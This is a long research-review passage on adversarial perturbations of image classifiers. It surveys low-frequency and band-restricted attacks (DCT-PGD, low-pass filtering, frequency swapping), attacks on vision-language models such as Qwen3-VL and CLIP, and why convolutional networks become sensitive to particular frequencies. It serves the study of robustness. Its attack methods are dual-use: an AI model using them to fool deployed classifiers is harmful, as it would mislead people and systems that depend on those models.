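*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2020; first released in 2018) proposed low-frequency attacks mainly for attackers who can see a network's outputs but not its weights. Such an attacker has to try many changes and keep the ones that help. Guo and colleagues reduced the number of tries by varying only the perturbation's low-frequency DCT values, setting the rest to zero and transforming the result back into pixels.

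Keeping only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction of a 224 × 224 image reduces the number of values per colour channel from 50,176 to 784. Guo and colleagues report that restricting the search to low frequencies cut the number of queries to the network by a factor of two to four. It also defeated defences that transform the image before classification, even when the attacker knew neither the network nor the defence.

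Fawzi and colleagues' result implies that an adversary confined to a random subspace with 1/64 of the dimensions needs a perturbation about eight times as long as an unrestricted adversary does. Guo and colleagues nevertheless found nearly optimal perturbations in the low-frequency subspace, using an attack with full access to the network. They concluded that adversarial examples are much denser in that subspace than in the space of all perturbations. The attack began to fail when they made the subspace very small.

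Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, used DCT masks to restrict perturbations to different frequencies. They found that the advantage of low-frequency perturbations came from the low frequencies themselves, not from searching fewer dimensions.

Sharma and colleagues found that restricting attacks to low frequencies gave a significant advantage only against defended networks. On NasNet, an undefended ImageNet network, low-frequency attacks did worse than unrestricted ones. But the best ImageNet defences they tested were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks. The researchers concluded that these defences relied on the assumption that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency.

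Restricting an attack to low frequencies can help if the attacker's search is imperfect, or if the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it on another. It can't help an attacker who has a perfect search and full knowledge of the network, because an unrestricted attack could choose any low-frequency perturbation too. The result therefore shows that the defences were less robust than standard attacks had suggested, but not that low frequencies are the weakest point of every defended network.

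### CIFAR-10 and larger photographs

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies relevant to adversarial examples depend on the dataset and are not always high or always low. To test individual frequencies, they used the DCT to keep only a chosen frequency band of the gradient at each PGD step. They then took the signs of the filtered gradient for an ℓ∞ attack, or scaled it to the step size for an ℓ2 attack.

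Maiya and colleagues numbered the frequencies from 0 to 63, from coarse to fine, and called this attack DCT-PGD. The ℓ2 version stays within the chosen band. They note that taking signs in the ℓ∞ version puts some energy outside the band. They kept this step so that they could also use the method with AutoAttack.

Most of their networks were ResNet-18s. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. They also measured how strongly the network's highest output score responded to each frequency of the perturbation during a PGD attack. The table's second and third columns show where this response was strongest. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which they removed frequencies during training.

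| Dataset | Standard training | Adversarial training | Accuracy lost when training drops 90% of the lowest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | high frequencies | lower frequencies | about 2 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | low to middle | low to middle, more concentrated | about 10 points |
| ImageNet | low to middle | low to middle, more concentrated | about 35 points |

Attacks restricted to a single frequency showed a similar pattern. High-frequency attacks were more successful against the standard CIFAR-10 network, and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness across frequencies but did not reverse the trend.

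A slight preference for high frequencies would fit both these CIFAR-10 results and those of Yin and colleagues, who found that PGD perturbations of a standard network were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies. Maiya and colleagues adjusted the colours of their gradient plots with histogram equalization, which makes small differences easier to see. The plots therefore show which frequencies had the strongest response, but not how much stronger it was.

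Other evidence supports a shift toward lower frequencies after adversarial training. On ImageNet, *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) found more low-frequency energy in perturbations made against an adversarially trained network than in those against a standard one. On CIFAR-10, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) found that high frequencies mattered less in PGD perturbations of an adversarially trained network.

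Differences in image size could make the datasets look more different than they are. A wave of 16 cycles has the highest frequency possible along one side of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, but only a seventh of the maximum for a 224-pixel image, the usual size for ImageNet. The same wave could therefore count as high-frequency in one dataset and low-frequency in the other. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on shrunken ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet images and report similar behaviour, which is evidence against this explanation. The finding also held for VGG-16, another convolutional network, and for ℓ2 attacks. These checks support a difference between datasets but don't show which property of the data causes it.

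For the experiment in the table's last column, the researchers divided the 64 frequencies into four bands of 16. They trained 36 networks per dataset, each on images with randomly chosen frequencies from one band removed, and tested them on complete images. Removing most of the lowest band hurt ImageNet training far more than CIFAR-10 training. On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, removing most of the highest band had little or no effect.

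The 35-point loss on ImageNet shows that the low frequencies of its images contain information that is hard to replace during training. The loss does not measure vulnerability, because nobody attacked these networks. A frequency band can be essential for accuracy and still be hard to attack if its features differ greatly between classes.

An earlier CIFAR-10 study removed one frequency at a time from an image, recorded the change in the network's score for a class, and concluded that adversarial training shifts importance from high to low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues also ran this test on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. On those datasets, the standard networks already depended more on low frequencies, and adversarial training changed the scores at all frequencies.

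### Training against one band at a time

Maiya and colleagues tested whether networks that become robust in one frequency band also become robust in others by adversarially training networks on perturbations from only one of the four bands. For a more detailed comparison, they trained 64 networks per dataset, each against a single frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency.

Each network resisted attacks at the frequencies used in its training. Networks trained against middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks over a fairly broad range, while those trained against low frequencies did so over a narrower one. Taking signs leaks energy into other frequencies, which probably gave every network some training outside its band. But energy can leak to both higher and lower frequencies, so leakage alone doesn't explain why training against high frequencies gave broader protection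 than training against low ones.

RBC Borealis had explained Sharma and colleagues' results by suggesting that defences designed to counter high-frequency perturbations might remain vulnerable to low-frequency ones. Maiya and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because they suggest that training against high frequencies can also protect against some other frequencies. The defences also differed in their training methods and budgets, so the explanation could hold for the networks Sharma and colleagues tested even if it is not a general rule.

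Maiya and colleagues' success with low-frequency training is compatible with Yin and colleagues' results, though Maiya and colleagues present it as evidence against them. They say Yin and colleagues had claimed that training on low-frequency perturbations doesn't protect against those frequencies. But Yin and colleagues' network trained on fog noise did become more robust to low-frequency waves, and the failure they reported was on actual fog. Their training noise was also random, not adversarial, as Maiya and colleagues acknowledge.

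Another experiment divided the perturbation budget unevenly among the four bands. Giving more of the budget to low frequencies made training most like ordinary adversarial training, with higher robust accuracy and lower standard accuracy. Standard accuracy was higher on every dataset except CIFAR-10 when high frequencies received more.

To vary this balance gradually, Maiya and colleagues used the step

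δ = λ·α·sign(g_low) + (1 − λ)·α·sign(g_high),

where g_low and g_high are the low- and high-frequency parts of the gradient, α is the step size, and λ sets the weight on low frequencies. As λ rose on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, robust accuracy generally rose and standard accuracy fell. At λ = 0.9, robust accuracy on ImageNet dropped sharply, which they attribute to neglecting frequencies 32 to 48. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, which they attribute to the importance of high frequencies in that dataset.

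Changing λ also changes the strength of the training perturbations. At λ = 0.5, a pixel moves by α only if the two signs agree. At λ = 0 or 1, every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by α. Some of the differences between networks could therefore come from this change in strength. Even so, the two sharp falls are good evidence that a network can't safely ignore a band that attackers can use.

### Filtering and swapping finished perturbations

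Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, studied which parts of finished perturbations cause errors. They attacked convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The attacks included FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, as well as an ℓ2 attack.

As a low-pass filter applied to each adversarial image was gradually widened to let in higher frequencies, the accuracy of standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 first rose to about 40%, because the images became easier to recognize, and then fell to zero. On unmodified images filtered the same way, accuracy kept rising to its normal level. When the filter let through only the lowest frequencies, accuracy was almost the same on both sets of images, so the low-frequency part of the perturbations had little effect.

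By contrast, the transformers' accuracy on adversarial images began to fall at low and middle frequencies. The accuracy gap between unmodified and adversarial images was already 10 to 20 points with narrow filters and grew quickly as Chen and colleagues widened them. They concluded that convolutional networks are mainly vulnerable to the middle and high frequencies of adversarial images, and transformers to the low and middle ones.

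Low-pass filtering also removes detail from the image. This can lower a network's confidence, so that even a weak remaining perturbation changes the prediction. Comparing the results with those for filtered, unperturbed images partly controls for this, but doesn't show what the remaining perturbation would do to an unfiltered image.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the original image complete by swapping frequencies instead of deleting them. They took the low frequencies from an adversarial image and the rest from the unmodified original. Because the Fourier transform is linear, the result is the original plus only the low-frequency part of the perturbation. They also did the reverse. Middle and high frequencies caused most of the damage in a standard ResNet-18, while low and middle frequencies caused most of it in an adversarially trained one.

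They used the swapping test only on these two convolutional networks, so their conclusion about transformers depends on the filtering test. The networks also differ in size and many design details, so the comparison doesn't show that the transformer architecture itself causes the difference.

The same study shows that the frequencies that gain the most energy do not necessarily cause the most errors. Chen and colleagues used a log ratio to compare the strength of each frequency in unmodified and adversarial images. The largest increases were at high frequencies, even for the adversarially trained network, although swapping showed that low and middle frequencies caused more of its errors. Natural images have so little high-frequency energy that even a weak perturbation can increase it by a large proportion.

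For standard convolutional networks on Tiny-ImageNet, Chen and colleagues emphasize middle and high frequencies, whereas Maiya and colleagues found the strongest response at low to middle frequencies. The two papers use different transforms and divide the spectrum differently, so their "middle" bands may overlap only partly. Maiya and colleagues also measured the network's response to small changes, while Chen and colleagues removed parts of complete perturbations. Neither paper reports an experiment that would resolve the difference between their findings.

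### Models that combine images and text

Two 2026 studies reached different conclusions about vision-language models, which process images together with text. One of them, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), attacked Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 multiple-choice questions about images. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on the perturbations, the success rate was 79.0% for low-frequency attacks, 82.25% for high-frequency attacks and 81.25% for unrestricted attacks. About 95% of the model's answers changed in each case.

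The low- and high-frequency success rates differ by the equivalent of only 13 questions out of 400, and Wani and colleagues conclude that the model is vulnerable across frequencies. Their attack filtered the perturbation after each sign step and then enforced the budget. Plots of the perturbations confirmed that this largely separated the bands.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP needed an ℓ∞ budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did with 2/255.

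Nie and colleagues also measured how far attacks on individual bands moved an image's embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP computes from the image. Low-frequency perturbations caused only small shifts, especially with budgets below 4/255. Removing middle and high frequencies from adversarial images changed their embeddings sharply, while the same filtering had much less effect on the embeddings of unmodified images and images with random noise. The adversarial perturbations therefore depended on those frequencies.

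Nie and colleagues compared four versions of CLIP on ImageNet and found that about 90% of the gradient energy was at middle and high frequencies. As with Fourier sensitivity, this share depends partly on how many waves each band contains. In one test, they give 0 to 30 as an example of a low-frequency range. If the low band is a circle with a radius of 30, it contains about 6% of the frequencies in a 224 × 224 image. The low band had 11% of the gradient energy in CLIP-B/16, so an average low-frequency wave would have about twice as much energy as an average higher-frequency one.

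The energy shares can also help explain the difference in budgets. For a linear score under an ℓ2 limit, the budget an attack needs is inversely proportional to the norm of the weights in its band. If the low band contains 11% of the energy and the high band 89%, the low-frequency attack needs √(89/11), or about 2.8, times the budget of the high-frequency attack. The observed factor is eight, and the ℓ∞ limit and CLIP's nonlinear response could account for some of the rest.

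Nie and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They show that the direction that makes CLIP's response to an image match its response to a blurred copy points against the adversarial perturbation. But their derivation assumes that the perturbation is mostly high-frequency, so it can explain why removing high frequencies weakens such an attack, but not why the attack uses them.

Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results:

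- **The model.** Qwen3-VL-2B may be more sensitive to low frequencies than CLIP is. However, Nie and colleagues report that the image encoder of an earlier Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL, follows the same trend as CLIP, which makes this explanation less likely.
- **The outcome.** Wani and colleagues recorded changes in multiple-choice answers, while Nie and colleagues' single-band test measured shifts in the embedding. A small shift can change an answer when two options have similar scores, and a much larger shift then adds nothing to the count.
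- **The budget.** Wani and colleagues compared the attacks only at 8/255. Suppose low-frequency attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B needed 4/255 and high-frequency attacks needed 0.5/255. The factor would still be eight, but both attacks would succeed at 8/255.

The outcome and budget together are the most plausible explanation, because even random noise from any frequency band changed about half of the Qwen model's answers. When nearly every attack changes the answer, it is hard to tell from success rates which frequencies are more efficient. The studies also enforced their budgets differently. Wani and colleagues limited the perturbation after filtering it, while Nie and colleagues limited it before filtering in their single-band test, so the pixel changes that reached CLIP could be larger or smaller than the stated ε.

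Needing a larger budget matters in practice if it makes the perturbation visible. Nie and colleagues saw obvious wavy patterns in low-frequency attacks at 16/255, and Sharma and colleagues also found perturbations of that size perceptible. But Maiya and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, where their usual budget was 4/255.

Without an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker may not need fine patterns. Nie and colleagues tested an attack that changes the colours of the whole image by applying a separate curve to each colour channel. It lowered CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2% and remained effective after low-pass filtering.

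## Why do networks become sensitive to particular frequencies?

Networks become sensitive to spatial frequencies that help them predict the labels of their training images. The architecture also matters, because it affects how easily a network learns a faint pattern. Researchers have shown each effect separately by changing either the training images or the architecture while keeping the other fixed.

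### How faint detail gets a large weight

Suppose a classifier measures two patterns in each image, one at a low spatial frequency and the other at a high one. In this made-up example, the strength of the low-frequency pattern averages 10 in class A and −10 in class B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each class. The high-frequency pattern averages 0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Within each class, the two strengths are independent and normally distributed, and the classes are equally common. The high-frequency pattern is 20 times fainter but predicts the label better, because its averages are two standard deviations from zero instead of one.

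The most accurate linear rule weights each pattern by its class A average divided by its variance. The weights are 10/100 = 0.1 for the first pattern and 0.5/0.0625 = 8 for the second. The rule classifies an image as A if the weighted sum is positive.

1. For class A images, the sum averages 0.1 × 10 + 8 × 0.5 = 5.
2. Its variance is 0.1² × 10² + 8² × 0.25² = 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24.
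3. The average lies 5/2.24 = 2.24 standard deviations above zero, and a normal variable stays above zero 98.7% of the time in that case.
4. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can lower the sum by the norm of the weights, √(0.1² + 8²) ≈ 8. The average falls to −3, which is 1.34 standard deviations below zero, and accuracy falls to about 9%.

With the low-frequency pattern alone, the average lies one standard deviation above zero, and the attack only reduces this to 0.9.

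| Patterns used | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| High frequency only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Low frequency only | 84.1% | 81.6% |

The rule gives faint detail more weight because it divides a pattern's average by its variance. If a pattern and its variation both become ten times fainter, the average falls by a factor of 10 and the variance by a factor of 100, so the weight rises tenfold. Standard accuracy stays the same, but an adversary can reverse the pattern with a perturbation a tenth as large. Natural images have little energy at high frequencies, so any predictive detail there is likely to be faint. The calculation doesn't depend on frequency, so if the low-frequency pattern were the faint one, it would be the fragile one.

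Training may not reach the most accurate rule, though. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights changes them in proportion to the class averages, 10 and 0.5. The resulting rule relies almost entirely on the low-frequency pattern and has about 84% standard and 82% robust accuracy. To reach the most accurate rule, later steps have to increase the relative weight on the faint pattern.

### What networks learn first

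*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu et al., 2019) argues that natural images contain high-frequency detail that predicts the label but that people barely see. Wang, Wu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, with waves of up to 12 cycles, and a high-frequency part with the rest. In eight examples, a ResNet-18 correctly classified the original and the high-frequency part but misclassified the low-frequency part, which people would find almost identical to the original.

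Wang and colleagues derive a trade-off from such cases. If removing an image's high frequencies changes the network's answer but not a person's, the network can't be both accurate and robust on that image once the allowed perturbation is larger than the removed part. This is true almost by definition, because removing the high frequencies is itself a successful attack. The trade-off explains ordinary adversarial examples only if the removed part is small enough to fit the usual perturbation limits, and the eight selected images can't show how often it is.

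They also tracked what a ResNet-18 learned during training by testing it on low-frequency versions of the training images. After one pass through the data, it correctly classified about 40% of the images when they contained only waves of up to four cycles. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels showed almost no learning when tested on those images, even after 300 passes. Wang and colleagues concluded that networks learn low frequencies first when these predict the labels, and show no preference when the labels are random. However, a network that has memorized exact images may fail on blurred copies whichever frequencies it used, which could also explain the shuffled-label result.

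To explain the order, they trained networks on only one part of the spectrum and tested them on complete images.

| Cutoff, in cycles | Accuracy after training below the cutoff | Accuracy after training above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

They suggest that a network learns low frequencies first because what it learns from them carries over better to new images, which makes the loss fall fastest early in training. The linear example behaves the same way. But the high frequencies contain more information than the table indicates. Networks trained only on frequencies above the cutoff were tested on complete images, and the strong low-frequency patterns in those images, which were absent from training, may have caused errors.

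Batch normalization may help networks learn faint detail. It rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, and Wang and colleagues found that networks using it picked up more information at both low and high frequencies. They suggest that it brings weak and strong signals closer in size. Rescaling both patterns in the linear example to a standard deviation of 1 would change their averages from 10 and 0.5 to 1 and 2, so training would favour the high-frequency pattern from the first step. The comparison is approximate because batch normalization doesn't rescale individual frequencies.

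If high-frequency detail caused most of a network's vulnerability, making the network ignore it should make it much more robust. Wang and colleagues smoothed the first layer of a trained network by adding neighbouring weights together. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while standard accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training reached 40.3% under the same attack. This is weak support for the explanation, but the test isn't decisive because, as Krishnamachari and colleagues point out, later layers can undo the smoothing.

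### Moving the useful information

The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) lists image frequency among the properties of training data that affect robustness. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested whether the data cause networks' sensitivity to particular frequencies by changing the frequencies in the training images and measuring the effect on each network's margins.

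The margin in a set of directions is the length of the shortest perturbation within those directions that changes the label. For a linear rule, it equals the absolute value of the score divided by the norm of the weights in those directions. In the linear example, an image with a score of 5 has a low-frequency margin of 5/0.1 = 50 and a high-frequency margin of 5/8, or about 0.6. A small margin in a set of directions shows that the classifier depends on them.

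Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues first built a dataset with 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the label and the other 99 contained only noise. A deep network had a median margin of 2.5 in the useful direction and 12.4 in the 99 noise directions together, so it depended mostly on the useful direction but also somewhat on the noise. A linear classifier depended less on the noise, with a median margin of 38.3 in the same 99 directions. That margin was still finite because a limited training set always contains some accidental correlations between noise and labels.

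Nobody knows in advance which directions are useful for classifying photographs, so the researchers measured margins along DCT frequencies. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while margins on CIFAR-10 were more even. These differences disappeared when the researchers measured margins along random directions, probably because each random direction mixed useful and useless frequencies.

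Then they reversed the order of the DCT frequencies in every image, swapping the lowest with the highest, and trained new networks on the results. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. The architecture hadn't changed, so the data must have determined where most of the sensitivity lay. The new margins weren't an exact mirror image of the old ones, so something else may also have affected them. The CIFAR-10 results were inconclusive because the margins there were nearly even to begin with.

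CIFAR-10 was more useful for testing the effect of removing information. The researchers kept only the lowest-frequency quarter of each image's DCT coefficients, a 16 × 16 square, and trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on the filtered images. It became almost insensitive to high frequencies but still classified 89.7% of unfiltered test images correctly, compared with 93.0% after ordinary training. An ordinarily trained DenseNet-121 classified only 27.5% of the filtered images correctly, so Wang and colleagues' eight examples were not rare exceptions. VGG-19 scored 61.4% on the same test, which suggests that some architectures depend on the removed detail much more than others.

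The sensitivity could also disappear and return during training. A network trained on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency images classified 86.6% of the low-frequency test images and 57.3% of the high-frequency ones correctly. After further training on low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on high-frequency images fell to 10.0%, the level of guessing, and its high-frequency margins grew. Training on the mixture again raised high-frequency accuracy to 59.1%. The high frequencies of CIFAR-10 therefore contain much more information about the labels than Wang and colleagues' 9–20% suggested.

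However, networks don't use every feature that predicts the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest-frequency quarter of the DCT entries from MNIST images, and a ResNet-18 trained on the filtered images still classified 98.7% of similarly filtered test images correctly. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST images depend little on the high frequencies, even though these are nearly enough to classify the digits.

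Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased margins most at high frequencies, which was less expected because the perturbations used in training had almost no high-frequency energy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that small changes to training images in some directions can make a network insensitive in others. A simpler explanation may be that if the network began to rely on high-frequency detail, PGD would attack that detail at the next step, so the network may never come to depend on it.

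### Why spectral bias doesn't settle the matter

Spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first, may seem to explain why networks learn low spatial frequencies early. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) describes learning from low to high frequencies as one principle that covers both images and functions.

How quickly a function varies as the image changes is separate from which spatial frequencies it depends on. Reversing the DCT frequencies of every image shows this. The reversal preserves the ℓ2 distance between any two images, so any function of the original images has a counterpart on the reversed images that varies just as quickly. If the original function depends on low spatial frequencies, its counterpart depends on high ones, and spectral bias gives no reason to prefer either. If spectral bias makes a network learn low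 spatial frequencies first on ordinary photographs, it should make the same network learn high ones first on reversed photographs.

Spectral bias can still contribute when combined with the statistics of natural images. To separate two classes by a faint pattern, a function has to change its output over a short distance in input space, which requires high function frequencies, whereas with a strong pattern it can change slowly. The strongest patterns in natural images have low spatial frequencies, so a network biased toward slowly changing functions may learn those patterns first.

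Another experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues fits this account. They gave a network two features that each predicted the label perfectly. The first was faint, but a linear rule could use it. The second was strong but alternated between the classes in steps of 10, so only a nonlinear rule could use it. When the first feature's size was below 0.2, the network almost ignored it and learned the alternating pattern. When its size was above 0.5, the network learned the linear rule instead.

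The alternating rule's output can change gradually over a distance of 10, while the linear rule's output has to change over a tiny distance. By that measure the alternating rule is simpler, even though its decision boundary has more pieces. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues offer a different explanation, that training tends to connect examples of the same class by straight paths. Under either explanation, the result limits what the linear example can show, because a real network may ignore a perfectly reliable feature if it is faint enough.

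### What convolutions do to waves

Convolutional layers give waves a special role. The small set of weights that such a layer applies at every position is called a kernel. If the image wraps around at its edges, the convolution is circular, and a wave that enters the layer comes out with the same frequency. For a row of N pixels and a wave of k cycles,

Σⱼ hⱼ cos(2πk(n − j)/N) = Aₖ cos(2πkn/N − φₖ),

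where the hⱼ are the kernel's weights. The layer multiplies the wave's height by Aₖ and shifts it by φₖ, but does nothing else to it. The kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) on a row of 32 pixels multiplies a wave of 4 cycles by 0.85, one of 8 cycles by 0.5 and one of 16 cycles by zero.

When several such layers are stacked with no nonlinear steps between them, their factors multiply. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that there is always a single wave, with some mixture of colours, that such a stack amplifies at least as much as any other input direction. This still holds if the stack includes batch normalization or a skip connection, which adds the stack's input to its output. The result motivated their single-wave attacks. The proof doesn't cover real networks, which are nonlinear, and a large disturbance inside a network doesn't necessarily change its classification.

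Their experiments give the idea some support. Adding one fixed wave, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, changed 35–50% of the predictions of four ImageNet networks. Random noise with the same limit changed 8–12%. Changing a single pixel by up to its full range almost never changed a prediction.

Tsuzuku and Sato also tested a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer receives every value from the layer before. In most cases it was not especially sensitive to any particular frequency. This suggests that convolution matters, but the network had only two hidden layers, so it also differed from the convolutional networks in depth.

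Convolution doesn't always produce this weakness. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 30/255, the most damaging wave changed at most 0.4% of the predictions of three convolutional networks. It changed 90.2% of a Wide ResNet's predictions, but that network was unusually fragile, and random noise alone changed 55.8%.

### Small kernels and faint signals

Tsuzuku and Sato's theory explains why networks are sensitive to waves, but it doesn't predict which frequencies they will be most sensitive to. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that small kernels bias networks towards high frequencies.

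They start from a 2018 theorem by Gunasekar, Lee, Soudry and Srebro about linear networks, in which training favours different solutions in different architectures. In a fully connected network, it favours a small sum of squared weights. In a network of L layers whose kernels are as wide as the image, it favours a small value of

Σ |βₖ|^(2/L),

where βₖ is the weight that the whole network gives to frequency k. With L = 4, giving two waves a weight of 1 each costs 2, while giving one wave a weight of 2 costs only √2. Training therefore concentrates the weight on a few frequencies, which can be low or high.

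Most image classifiers use kernels only a few pixels wide. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a pattern confined to a small space can't also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. In an image 32 pixels wide, the smooth kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) still lets through a wave of 8 cycles at half its amplitude, while a 32-pixel kernel could block everything except the constant pattern. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide and found that smaller kernels had a larger share of their energy at high frequencies. The difference grew with depth.

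The uncertainty principle alone predicts that a small kernel will respond to a broad range of frequencies, not that it will favour high ones. Changing the signs of the outer weights in (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) gives (−1/4, 1/2, −1/4), which blocks the constant pattern and passes the highest frequency unchanged. Small kernels can therefore favour either end of the spectrum equally well. If low frequencies are the most useful for fitting the data, a small kernel will still let through some higher ones, which could explain the extra high-frequency energy without any preference for high frequencies.

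Ortega Caro and colleagues compared four network designs on CIFAR-10 to find out which property of a convolution matters. They attacked each network with PGD and averaged the spectra of the perturbations. Perturbations against networks with small kernels had the most energy at high frequencies. Perturbations against locally connected networks, which use equally small windows but learn separate weights at each position, had much less, especially when the networks were deep. Small windows were therefore not enough to cause the effect without shared weights.

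They then hid a different faint signal in the images of each class, in both the training and test sets, and checked which networks learned to use it. The signals occupied a narrow band of low, medium or high frequencies. They made the high-frequency signal a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one because high frequencies are weaker in natural images. The table gives test accuracies for linear networks with three hidden layers, which reached roughly 40% without a signal.

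| Architecture | Low-frequency signal | Medium-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Convolution, kernels as wide as the image | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small windows, separate weights | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolution, small kernels | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

This is the best evidence that architecture matters. All four designs saw the same images. The fully connected network could represent any linear rule that the small-kernel network could, but it failed to learn this one, so the difference came from training, not capacity. The hidden signal was faint and reliable, like the high-frequency pattern in the linear example, but only the small-kernel network learned to weight it heavily enough. Depth also helped, since that network reached only 53.6% on the high-frequency signal with one hidden layer instead of three.

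Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested vision transformers, comparing ones with about 80% accuracy to a ResNet-18 whose training they had stopped at a similar accuracy. Perturbations against the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those against the ResNet. A transformer's first layer applies the same weights to every patch of the image, much as a convolution does. When the researchers gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations shifted to even lower frequencies.

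None of these changes made the networks robust. PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every architecture, so the architecture affected which frequencies an attack used but not whether it worked. The effect appeared on CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, probably because the low frequencies of MNIST already predict the labels so well that training gains little from the rest. Ortega Caro and colleagues instead suggest that MNIST has no useful high-frequency information, but the 98.7% accuracy on filtered MNIST images contradicts this.

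### Downsampling can disguise high frequencies

Many networks downsample the image, for example by keeping only every second value. This can turn a high frequency into a low one, an effect called aliasing. On a row of 32 pixels, a wave of 14 cycles and a wave of 2 cycles can have the same values at every second pixel. Later layers then receive the same input from both, unless an earlier layer has weakened the 14-cycle wave.

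Tsuzuku and Sato proved that a layer that skips pixels mixes groups of frequencies, so the direction it amplifies most may combine several waves instead of one. An attacker could in principle exploit this mixing by adding fine detail that the network then processes as coarse shape. Tsuzuku and Sato did not isolate the effect in an experiment, so how much it contributes to real adversarial examples is unknown.

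### Separating data from architecture

The training data explain why small margins moved when the frequencies in the images moved, and why high-frequency sensitivity disappeared when the high frequencies were removed, but not why four designs trained on the same images differed so much in their use of a hidden signal. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report similar margins across architectures on each dataset. However, all of their image networks were convolutional, so they couldn't test the effect of convolution, the property that mattered most to Ortega Caro and colleagues.

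The supplementary results on reversed images also provide evidence about architecture. Reversal preserves ℓ2 distances, so the best possible robust accuracy under an ℓ2 budget is the same for ordinary and reversed images, apart from the limits on pixel values. Any other difference in robust accuracy must come from the network or its training. The table uses budgets of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for MNIST.

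| Dataset and network | Standard accuracy after standard training, ordinary / reversed | Robust accuracy after adversarial training, ordinary / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 89.39% / 87.42% | 50.15% / 35.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.05% / 88.67% | 52.38% / 37.24% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.03% / 91.19% | 54.86% / 42.32% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.53% / 99.52% | 80.26% / 81.97% |

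On CIFAR-10, reversing the frequencies lowered standard accuracy by at most two points but robust accuracy by 13 to 15 points. These convolutional networks seem to suit the frequency order of natural images, and this matters much more for robustness than for standard accuracy. The researchers hadn't tuned the training for reversed images, which may account for part of the drop.

A cleaner experiment would train all four of Ortega Caro and colleagues' designs on both ordinary and reversed images and measure the margins at each frequency. The fully connected network would be the control. Gradient descent from normally distributed random weights treats the two versions identically, so this network's high- and low-frequency margins should swap completely. If small kernels inherently favour high frequencies, they should add high-frequency sensitivity on both versions. If they only spread sensitivity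 beyond the useful frequencies, they should add it at high frequencies on ordinary images and at low frequencies on reversed ones.

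## Does shifting a model towards low frequencies make it robust?

Shifting a network towards low spatial frequencies makes it at best slightly more robust to adversarial perturbations. Networks that resist attacks tend to rely on low frequencies, but when researchers imposed this reliance directly, even large shifts improved robustness only a little. The benefits are much clearer for blurred and low-resolution images, which have already lost their high frequencies.

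Robustness and low-frequency reliance could go together even if neither causes the other. PGD attacks any faint detail that a network starts to use, so adversarial training could push the network towards low frequencies as a side effect. Better features could also produce both. To test whether low-frequency reliance makes a network robust, a researcher has to change that reliance on its own and then attack the network.

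### Evidence that the two go together

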